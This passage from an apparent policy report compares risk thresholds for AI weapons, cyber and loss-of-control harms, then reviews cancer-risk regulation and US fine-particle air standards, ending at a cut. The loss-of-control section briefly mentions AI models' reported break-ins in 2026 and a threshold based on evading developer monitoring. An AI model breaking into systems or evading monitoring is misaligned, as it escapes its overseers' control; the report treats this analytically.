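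The simplest measure is the probability of a harm of a given severity. A developer might set the limit in each category at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills at least 1,000 people. This measure ignores how many more than 1,000 die. Suppose weapons incidents of that size kill 100,000 people on average and cyber incidents kill 2,000. The same limit then allows an expected 10 deaths a year from weapons and 0.2 from cyberattacks, a fiftyfold difference.

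Setting the limits so that expected harm is equal removes that difference. If the developer accepts 10 expected deaths a year in each category, the weapons limit stays at 1 in 10,000 and the cyber limit rises to 1 in 200. Many people would find a limit of 1 in 200 shocking. It also depends on the average size of the worst disasters, which is among the least certain numbers in the field.

A third approach is to equalise the cost of removing one more unit of risk in each category. Suppose biology and cybersecurity each account for 10 expected deaths a year, and preventing one more death costs $2 million in biology and $20 million in cybersecurity. Moving $4 million from cybersecurity to biology prevents 2 expected deaths and adds 0.2. The developer should keep moving money until the two costs match, which will leave biology below 10 expected deaths and cybersecurity above. Koessler and colleagues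 argue that setting risk thresholds at the same level in the same units leads, if done well, to a consistent allocation of safety resources. If "consistent" means preventing the most harm for the money, equal thresholds achieve this only when removing one more unit of risk costs the same in every category.

The fourth measure is the chance that a test misses a dangerous model. Suppose a model is dangerous at a true score of 50 in either category, and that test scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 2 points in cyber and 8 in biology, where the tests are small trials with human novices. To miss only 5% of models that are exactly at the line, the developer must apply safeguards at test scores 1.645 standard deviations below it, which is 46.7 in cyber and 36.8 in biology. With the same miss rate in both categories, a model with a true score of 40 in each would set off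 a false alarm about 65% of the time in biology and almost never in cyber.

These definitions conflict less if each is used for a different purpose. Probability at a fixed severity suits the limit itself because it requires the fewest guesses. The developer can add a second limit for larger disasters, such as a 1 in a million chance of 100,000 deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries commonly set several such pairs of probability and severity. Once every category is within its limits, the developer can use cost to decide where to spend next. It can use the chance of a miss to set the safety margin.

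### Working back from a limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues proposed the core of a method in 2024, when they suggested deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Applied across categories, it has four steps:

1. Fix a severity that means the same thing in every category, and a maximum probability for it.
2. Build a risk model for each category, from what the AI can do to the harm.
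3. Work back to the capability at which the risk reaches the limit.
4. Subtract a safety margin.

Researchers have since built risk models for biology and cybersecurity. Companies have made less progress on the first step. Their frameworks barely define how much risk they accept.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people, and assume at first that it does not change how many people try to cause one. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate. If terrorists make 5 attempts a year with weapons, the limit lets the model raise their success rate by up to 0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. If attackers make 500 attempts a year to cause an equally severe cyber incident, the limit lets it raise their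 success rate by up to 0.00002 percentage points.

Equal limits on uplift are therefore not equally strict. A developer that allowed 0.002 points of uplift for both weapons and cyberattacks would accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 from weapons and about 1 in 100 from cyberattacks. Limits on relative increases have a similar flaw. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

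The model may also attract new attackers. Suppose a weapons attempt without AI succeeds 0.001% of the time, and the model raises the number of attempts from 5 to 10. The extra attempts add 0.005 percentage points of risk, half the limit, even if the model doesn't make any attempt more likely to succeed. The other half, spread over 10 attempts, allows the success rate to rise by 0.0005 percentage points, a quarter of the increase allowed with 5 attempts.

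For the third step, the developer needs to know how success depends on test scores. In the simpler case with fixed attempts, suppose experts judge that every 10 points a model scores above 40 on a laboratory test raises the success rate of weapons attempts by 0.0005 percentage points. The allowance of 0.002 percentage points is used up at a score of 80. If the developer subtracts 13 points for noise in the test and 5 for how much the model may improve before the next test, it should act at 62. For cyberattacks, suppose every 10 points above 40 adds 0.00001 percentage points. The allowance is used up at 60, and with margins of 3 and 5 points the developer should act at 52. Both triggers correspond to the same risk. If the developer set both at 60 for consistency, the cyber trigger would be too lax.

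Thresholds based on test results do not allow this comparison. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tests models against the Shanghai framework, recommends warning levels of 0.6 on a benchmark for helping cyberattackers and 0.5 on a benchmark for cyberattacks by the model itself. On both, a higher score means a safer model. These levels give testers something definite to check, but they do not show whether both allow the same amount of risk.

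Equal limits can also differ in strictness because of the time period and the range of scenarios they cover. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period fits the business cycle but may leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The same period would include most cyberattacks, so an equal limit would be laxer for weapons. A category that covers fewer scenarios should also have a lower limit, because it represents a smaller part of the total risk. US rocket launch regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same.

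### How much money equals a death

Setting thresholds at the same level of severity requires an exchange rate between lives and money, because weapons mainly kill people and cyberattacks mainly cost money. Any definition of severe harm that gives both a number of people and a sum of money implies such a rate.

The current texts of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the RAISE Act (New York State Senate) use the same pair of figures. The RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Researchers use other ratios of deaths to dollars. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) asked about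 outbreaks that cause 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers events that cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Definition or estimate | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
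| Original RAISE Act, since replaced | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Righetti's conversion | 12,000 dead | About $100 billion | About $8 million |
| Survey on disease outbreaks | 100,000 dead | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| 2026 survey on harm from AI | 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion |

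The highest rate is 240 times the lowest. OpenAI's figure is approximate because "thousands" could mean 2,000 people or nearly 10,000, and "hundreds of billions" could mean $200 billion or nearly $1 trillion. The rate could therefore be anywhere from about $20 million to $500 million. OpenAI's separate compliance document uses 50 deaths and $1 billion, which implies a rate of $20 million.

A definition whose dollar threshold is high relative to its death threshold is laxer for cyberattacks than for weapons. At Righetti's rate, $200 billion is equivalent to about 24,000 deaths. An attack that kills 2,000 people would count as severe under OpenAI's framework, but a purely financial attack would have to do about twelve times as much harm to count. Under SB 53, it would have to do only 2.4 times as much, since $1 billion is equivalent to about 120 deaths.

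Injuries complicate the comparison because SB 53 also covers an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, those injuries equal about 5 deaths, and setting them against $1 billion raises the implied value of a death to about $200 million. New York's law also excludes falls in the value of equity from property damage, which could matter for a cyberattack whose main cost is a collapse in share prices. Legislators may simply have chosen round numbers, but a developer that uses the definition as its common severity level still adopts the exchange rate it implies between deaths and dollars.

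### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence is best for biology, although it consists mostly of judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

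The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% with safeguards against jailbreaks and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but the remaining 0.1 percentage points would still be ten times the 1 in 10,000 limit in the example.

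Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the conditional forecasts were sound, the estimated risk should then have been near 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, the median risk estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The groups and questions differed somewhat, but the result suggests that passing the virology test changed risk estimates less than the experts had predicted.

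Righetti built a risk model for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. It has six parameters:

- how many people of each type there are
- what share could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would still catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
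- how many people would then die

Righetti used the model to estimate the effect of AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and also helps attackers with planning. The number of people who could carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability rises proportionally less than the number of capable people, partly because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

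These figures make it possible to try the third step of the procedure. If a model enables an extra 10% of graduates and also helps with planning, it adds about 0.85 percentage points of annual risk. If risk rises in proportion, the model reaches a limit of 1 in 10,000 when it enables an extra 0.12% of graduates, or about one in 850. If 1% would succeed without the model, a trial would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect this change reliably, so a developer with that limit could not test directly whether a model was below it. The developer would have to assume that any capable model was above the limit and rely on safeguards, or admit that it was accepting more risk.

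In the largest trial described by Parry and colleagues, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from summer 2025. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 12% and 27% respectively, and virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

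### Evidence on cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data, which SaferAI has used to build risk models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes the method. For each type, SaferAI first estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimated ranges for how these numbers would change if AI could solve particular tasks on two cyber benchmarks. A computer simulation repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a range for total annual damage.

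With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The estimates were significantly higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks than for the late-2025 AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other models, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts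 predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The method may therefore produce lower estimates of cyber risk than human experts would.

Even with exact numbers, researchers could not tell whether the cyber and biology thresholds were equally strict, because the cyber models give expected annual damage and the biology survey gives the probability of a disaster above a fixed size. An expected loss of $500 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks costing $500,000 each, or from a 1 in 20 chance of a single $10 billion attack. Only the $10 billion attack would count as catastrophic under SB 53. To compare the categories, researchers would need to estimate how cyber losses are spread across incidents, or extend the biology estimates to cover average deaths, as Righetti did.

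### Loss of control has no base rate

There is no record of catastrophes caused by loss of control of AI. Koessler and colleagues class loss of control as a new risk, whereas AI adds to an existing risk of cyberattacks. A threshold for loss of control should therefore limit the total risk rather than the increase over a baseline.

The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing that a type of model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would therefore take about 30,000 model-years without one, but developers replace their models within months.

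Tests of behaviour have the same difficulty. Suppose a developer's agents perform 10 million long tasks a year, each with the same small chance of a catastrophic loss of control. To keep the total risk within 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance per task must be no more than 1 in 100 billion. If testers run 10,000 tasks without a failure, they have shown only that the chance per task is probably below 3 in 10,000.

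Near misses, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, provide a little more evidence. If two such incidents happened every year, meeting the limit would require that no more than 1 in 20,000 became a catastrophe. Two cases are too few to show that the proportion is that low, and it could change as models become more capable.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, but the estimate covers every kind of AI-driven event and does not separate the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

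For now, it makes more sense to base the autonomy threshold on abilities, such as whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring. If a model cannot evade monitoring, the number of tasks it performs matters much less. But nobody can yet show that such a threshold is as strict as the ones for weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether the numbers are invented precision

There is good evidence for the objection that this arithmetic lends authority to guesses. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Experts expected high scores on the virology test too late and practical help for novices too early, so their errors went in both directions. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

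The usual reply is that a capability threshold contains the same judgement, only less visibly. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can encode risk tolerance implicitly. SaferAI argues in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then struggle to examine it. A developer that acts only when a model enables an extra 10% of graduates to make influenza virus is willing to release one that enables an extra 9%. On Righetti's figures, and again assuming that risk rises in proportion, that developer would be accepting about 0.77 percentage points of added risk a year, or 1 in 130, whether or not anyone had calculated it.

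I find the reply convincing as far as it goes.

 It shows that a developer cannot avoid the judgement by avoiding numbers, but it does not make the numbers any more accurate.

Rough numbers are good enough for some comparisons. In the example with 5 and 500 attempts, even if each figure were wrong by a factor of three, cyber attempts would outnumber weapons attempts by at least eleven to one, so equal uplift would still be far too lax for cyber. But when forecasts differ 200-fold, nobody can tell whether one threshold is twice as strict as another. Developers should therefore give ranges and correct only the differences that are too large for the uncertainty to explain.

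Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's cyber study, points out that predictions that use words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong. The forecasters in the laboratory study could see that 27% was far from 5.2%, and their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together afterwards. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may reflect conformity.

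Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors to make it harder for a company to steer the result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another might estimate how much it helps them release the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily tell which answer would keep the total below the limit.

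## How evenly health and safety regulators have set their limits

For decades, American agencies set limits on carcinogens and other hazards one at a time, under different laws, and nobody was responsible for making the limits consistent. Researchers could compare them only because the agencies had published their estimates of risk, and often of cost, with each decision. The limits seem fairly consistent in the risk they left to the most exposed person, but very inconsistent in cost per life saved.

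### When agencies acted on cancer risks

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens. They used the agencies' own figures from before each decision, including the most exposed person's lifetime chance of getting cancer and the number of cancer deaths expected each year among everyone exposed. They plotted these two figures against each other and looked at which risks the agencies had acted to reduce.

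Agencies always acted on risks above the chart's upper line, which fell from a lifetime risk of about 4 in 1,000 for hazards to small populations to about 3 in 10,000 for hazards to the whole country. They never acted on risks below the lower line, which fell from 1 in 10,000 for small populations to 1 in a million for the whole country. Between the lines, the decision depended mostly on cost. Agencies regulated a substance if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, although this finding rests on only 23 chemicals.

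Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. But the two lines on the chart are 40-fold apart for small populations and 300-fold apart for the whole country, which leaves room for very different limits. The agencies also used upper estimates of risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, put deaths from the sweetener saccharin at up to 1,200 a year and said the true number could be zero. If one agency overestimated more than another, two hazards at the same point on the chart could pose quite different risks.

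*A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) compared the limits written into laws and regulations and found no coherent pattern. The table gives some of the levels in force at the time.

| Agency or law | What the level applied to | Lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Radon in homes (advice only) | 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public exposure from nuclear plants | About 3.5 in 1,000 |
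| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Benchmark for a "significant" risk to workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| EPA | Disposal of spent nuclear fuel | 5 in 10,000 |
| California's Proposition 65 | Releases of listed carcinogens | 1 in 100,000 |
| FDA | Residues of animal drugs in meat | 1 in a million |
| FDA | Colour additives in food | Zero |

Some of these gaps are smaller in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limits allowed the public at least ten times as much risk as the EPA's usually did. But the EPA tended to set strict limits and then grant exemptions, while the Commission set looser limits and made plants go below them where practical. The two agencies concluded in 1993 that these approaches had largely the same practical effect.

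### What each saved life cost

In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compared the cost per life saved of 44 federal rules that agencies had adopted, proposed or rejected. A 1967 rule on car steering columns that collapse in a crash cost about $100,000 per life saved. OSHA's 1978 limit on arsenic cost $92.5 million, and its proposed limit on formaldehyde would have cost $72 billion. Leaving out the rejected rules, the median was $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules, about 75 times as much.

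The arsenic rule shows how regulators can be consistent about risk but not about cost. The workers it protected faced an annual risk of nearly 2 in 1,000. That is far above the upper line on the 1987 chart, beyond which agencies acted regardless of cost.

Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues extended the comparison to medicine in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published analyses of 587 measures, adjusted them to common definitions where they could, and calculated the cost per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and the most expensive cost $99 billion per year of life saved. In a follow-up covering 185 measures, Tengs and Graham estimated that spending the same money on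 the most effective ones could save another 60,200 lives a year.

### Heinzerling's objections

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticised both sets of comparisons. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) found that the EPA had adopted only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, but that Tengs and Graham had treated at least 59 of the others as partly in force. If nobody was spending money on those measures, there was none to move to better ones. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, Heinzerling (2002) reports Tengs's answer that experts believed some companies had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that companies would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved when other people get most of the benefit.

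The 1995 study also counted some measures more than once. One analysis of arsenic controls at glass plants put the cost at $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another put it at $51 million. The 22-fold gap comes from disagreement between analysts, so it isn't evidence that regulators were inconsistent.

Heinzerling's second objection is that the 1995 study leaves out the benefits of preventing nonfatal illness or protecting a river. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures also have uncounted benefits. That is true, but the omission probably understates the value of pollution controls more, because they can protect rivers as well as people, while a measure such as a helmet law cannot. Morrall had allowed for some of the omitted benefits by treating 50 avoided hospital stays as equal to one life saved.

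Discounting makes the largest difference. It reduces the value of a benefit the later it arrives, and cancer often appears decades after exposure. At Morrall's rate of 10% a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for about a seventeenth as much as preventing one today. At the 5% rate Tengs and Graham used, it counts for a little under a quarter as much. If every cancer rule in Morrall's table prevented deaths 30 years after the money was spent, and every safety rule prevented them immediately, the 75-fold gap between the two medians would shrink to about 19-fold at 5% and to about 4-fold with no discounting.

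Tengs defended discounting future lives with an old argument. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to about $4.3 million in 30 years. If future lives count fully and the price of saving one stays the same, the money will always save more lives later, so nobody would ever spend it. Heinzerling replied that the price may rise, and that preventing later deaths from pollution requires stopping the pollution now.

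In *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), Donohue separated the effects of Heinzerling's objections to Morrall's table. Donohue counted 22 of the 44 rules that Morrall had judged not worth their cost. Heinzerling's other corrections, such as removing rules that agencies never adopted, cut the number to 11, and setting the discount rate to zero cut it to 2. Donohue saw a good case that a 10% discount rate was too high but defended a lower, positive rate. In *Saving Lives* (2003), Morrall replied that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He also extended the work to 76 rules that agencies issued between 1967 and 2001, so the objection about unadopted rules does not apply to them. The costs still differed widely, and cancer rules remained less cost-effective than safety rules.

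But a wide range of costs does not prove that regulators applied different standards. An agency that adopts a rule at $100,000 per life saved shows only that it thinks a life is worth at least that much. In Morrall's 1986 table, the most expensive adopted rule cost $132 million per life saved and the cheapest rejected one cost $142 million. A single ceiling between those figures would be absurdly high, but it could explain every final decision in the table. Better evidence of unevenness would be a case where one agency rejected a cheap way to save lives while another adopted an expensive one. The comparison should therefore include unadopted measures, as long as nobody counts their costs as money already spent. Heinzerling does not object to including them on those terms.

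### Two common scales

In 1989 the EPA used a common scale to set limits on benzene, a carcinogen that escapes from chemical plants and fuel storage tanks. The Clean Air Act required the agency to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". According to Sadowitz and Graham, the EPA first sought to limit the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk to about 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost. It then sought to limit the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost, feasibility and scientific uncertainty into account. A plant that posed a risk of 3 in 10,000 would have to cut it by two-thirds even if that was expensive, but cost could limit any further cuts.

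This ceiling was much stricter than earlier practice implied. The 1987 review had found that agencies never acted on risks below 1 in 10,000 when few people were exposed, whereas the EPA now treated that level as the most it would accept. The EPA's Superfund programme for cleaning up contaminated land used the same band. Because the band spans a factor of 100, two limits within it can differ greatly in strictness.

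The British nuclear limits mentioned earlier belong to a scale that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed in 1988 and applied more generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The ceiling for the public is still a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, but workers may face up to 1 in 1,000. The broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million for both groups. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE also proposed a separate limit for disasters, under which the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

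Britain's HSE and the American EPA both set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for risk to the public, but HSE's is an annual risk and the EPA's is a lifetime risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 7 in 1,000 over 70 years, or 70 times the EPA's ceiling. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level comes to about 7 in 100,000 over a lifetime, slightly below the EPA's ceiling. HSE also counts deaths from both accidents and disease, while the EPA's band concerns cancer. British firms must usually go well below HSE's ceiling, so the risk HSE allows in practice is lower than the ceiling suggests.

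### Mistakes and good reasons

Differences between the laws explain some of the unevenness. Morrall points out that American safety laws require "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while several health laws require nearly absolute protection. Sadowitz and Graham think this explains less than it seems to, because most laws describe the required protection only in words and let agencies choose the numbers.

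A law can also require a difference that makes little sense. In the early 1990s, American law allowed small cancer risks from pesticide residues on raw food if the benefits justified them, but allowed no risk from the same residues if they became concentrated in processed food. The EPA tried to apply a cancer risk limit of 1 in a million to both, but a court stopped it in 1992. Having two standards did not protect consumers any better.

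Consent is a better reason, and it makes HSE's higher limit for workers defensible. Workers usually know more about the dangers of their job than neighbours know about a nearby factory, and they are paid for the work. But the argument is weaker for people with little choice of job, and it does not show why the limit should be ten times higher rather than two or fifty.

The number of people exposed to a risk also matters. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 leads to an expected 0.05 cancers among 500 people, while a risk of 1 in a million leads to 5 among 5 million people. It is therefore reasonable to set a stricter individual limit for hazards that reach more people, as agencies in the 1987 chart did. But regulators should not leave a small group with a very high risk just because the expected total is low.

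Weak evidence can justify either a looser or a stricter limit. For hazardous waste incinerators, the EPA allowed a risk of 1 in a million from chemicals with stronger evidence of causing cancer in people, and 1 in 100,000 from those with weaker evidence. If the possible harm is catastrophic, weak evidence may instead justify a stricter limit. An agency can also apply the same caution twice. If it uses a risk estimate that is already five times too high and then makes the limit five times stricter to allow for uncertainty, the limit will be 25 times stricter than one based on an accurate estimate with no such allowance.

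When limits are uneven, outsiders often cannot tell whether the agency made a mistake or had a good reason, because it never recorded a reason. The US General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined three FDA and OSHA cases in 1987 and found the risk estimates generally adequate but the basis for the decisions unclear.

### Auditing a set of thresholds

An auditor can check a regulator's limits, or an AI developer's, in six steps:

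1. Convert every threshold to the same units. State whether it covers a year or a lifetime, one person or everyone, and the risk before or after safeguards.
2. List past decisions, including cases where the organisation considered acting and did not. Record the risk estimate it had at the time, and any exemptions it granted.
3. In each harm category, find the highest risk the organisation tolerated and the lowest risk it acted on, then compare these levels across categories.
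4. Estimate what it would cost to remove a little more risk in each category. Use several discount rates, and keep rejected measures separate from money already spent.
5. Work out how much of each gap errors in the estimates could explain. For the rest, look for a recorded reason and ask whether it justifies a gap of that size.
6. Change the thresholds that have no adequate reason behind them, or publish the reason for keeping them.

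Suppose a developer's records show that it added safeguards against biological weapons at an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, but released a model without extra safeguards when the estimated risk from cyberattacks was 1 in 1,000. If both figures refer to equally severe harm, the gap is 50-fold. If each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of five, errors could explain at most a 25-fold gap. The developer would have to justify or remove the remaining difference, which is at least twofold.

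## Setting limits one air pollutant at a time

When the EPA set its 1989 limits on benzene, it could consider cost once it had dealt with the highest risks. The same law forbids it to consider cost when setting limits for six common pollutants: particles, ozone, nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides, lead and carbon monoxide. Each has its own National Ambient Air Quality Standard, which limits how much of it outdoor air may contain, but no standard covers the mixture people breathe. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) explains that primary standards protect public health and secondary standards protect public welfare, which includes crops and lakes.

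### How the EPA sets a standard

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, describes the procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The EPA lists a pollutant, publishes a scientific assessment of its effects, and sets a standard at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". It must thoroughly review the science and the standard at least every five years. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, recommends changes. The head of the EPA decides, but must explain any important departure from the panel's advice.

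In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" from this decision. In the 2026 case, industry groups and states argued that the EPA must at least consider cost when deciding whether to revise a standard, because the Act calls for revisions that are "appropriate". The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that this word requires some attention to cost in a different part of the Act. The D.C. Circuit replied that weighing cost at either stage would have the same forbidden effect. The EPA also may not consider whether every area can meet the limit. States can take cost and feasibility into account later, when they plan how to comply.

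Particles and ozone do some harm at any concentration above zero, so no achievable limit protects everyone. An official who isn't allowed to cite cost can explain why a limit of 12 is too high, but will find it harder to explain why 9 is low enough when 8 would prevent more deaths. The Supreme Court accepted in 2001 that such pollutants call for "judgments of degree" and left those judgments to the EPA. Setting the standard therefore means deciding how much harm to tolerate, but the EPA doesn't have to state that amount as a probability.

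A limit of 9 also means little until the EPA has set the other three parts of the standard: what monitors measure, over what period and with which statistic. The table gives all four parts for fine particles (PM2.5), which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across. The levels, in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), come from the EPA's *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*.

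| Part | Annual standard | 24-hour standard |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator (what monitors measure) | Mass of fine particles | Mass of fine particles |
| Averaging time | One year | 24 hours |
| Form (the statistic that counts) | Mean of three years' annual averages | Mean of three years' 98th-percentile days |
| Level | 9.0 µg/m³ | 35 µg/m³ |

The form of a standard can matter as much as its level. With a reading every day, the 98th percentile is the eighth-highest day of the year, so the seven worst days do not count towards the 24-hour standard. If a monitor reads 150 µg/m³ on seven smoky days each year and 6 on all the others, the annual average is about 8.8 and the eighth-highest day is 6. The area meets both standards, even though its residents breathe air at more than four times the 24-hour level on seven days a year.

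### From 12 to 9 micrograms

In December 2020 the EPA kept the annual limit at 12 µg/m³, and in February 2024 it cut the limit to 9. This was partly because of new research, but the EPA also summarised the research differently in the two decisions. Each study that links long-term exposure to early death has a mean concentration, which is the average level its participants were exposed to. In 2020 the EPA emphasised the average of those means across American studies, which was 13.5, so a limit of 12 looked adequate. In 2024 it took the lowest mean in the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

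The advisory panel was split in 2020. In the later review, all its members thought 12 was too high, with a majority favouring 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Most of the members had changed in between, but one of the two people who served both times supported 12 in the first review and rejected it in the second, so the result may not have depended only on who sat on the panel.

Industry groups argued that 10 would have been enough. The EPA had found that a limit up to 15% to 18% above a study's mean would generally keep people's exposure below that mean, and 15% above a mean of 9.3 is 10.7. The EPA chose 9 because it also wanted to protect people who live where particle levels are highest. The D.C. Circuit accepted this. It required the EPA to consider the evidence and explain its choice, but not to show that 9 was the only reasonable limit.

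In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked the court to strike down the agency's own rule. The court upheld the standard on 26 June 2026. On 17 July, a federal court in California gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the standard, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). States must then plan how to bring those areas into compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), other business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling, including the question of cost. The limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

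### What separate standards achieved

According to the EPA, combined emissions of the common pollutants and the chemicals that form them fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020. Rules for cars and power plants caused much of that drop, so the air standards were not solely responsible. Johns, Stanek and colleagues (2012) argue in *Practical Advancement of Multipollutant Scientific and Risk Assessment Approaches* that the EPA should now study pollutants together, but even they think that working on one pollutant at a time has succeeded.

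Separate standards are also easier to apply and defend. Scientists can assess the research on one pollutant without first settling how all six interact. An average above 9.0 shows that an area has failed, whichever road or factory the particles came from. When somebody sues, a court can compare the limit with the evidence, as the D.C. Circuit did when it compared the limit of 9 with 9.3, the lowest mean in the key studies. Several of the court's earlier rulings had upheld the same method of setting a limit somewhat below the lowest mean.

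A clear test does not prevent disputes over results near the limit. Jones describes concerns that a common type of particle monitor may read too high, and states can ask the EPA to exclude biased data. If a monitor shows an average of 9.6 but reads 10% too high, the true figure is about 8.7 and the area passes.

### The case for managing pollutants together

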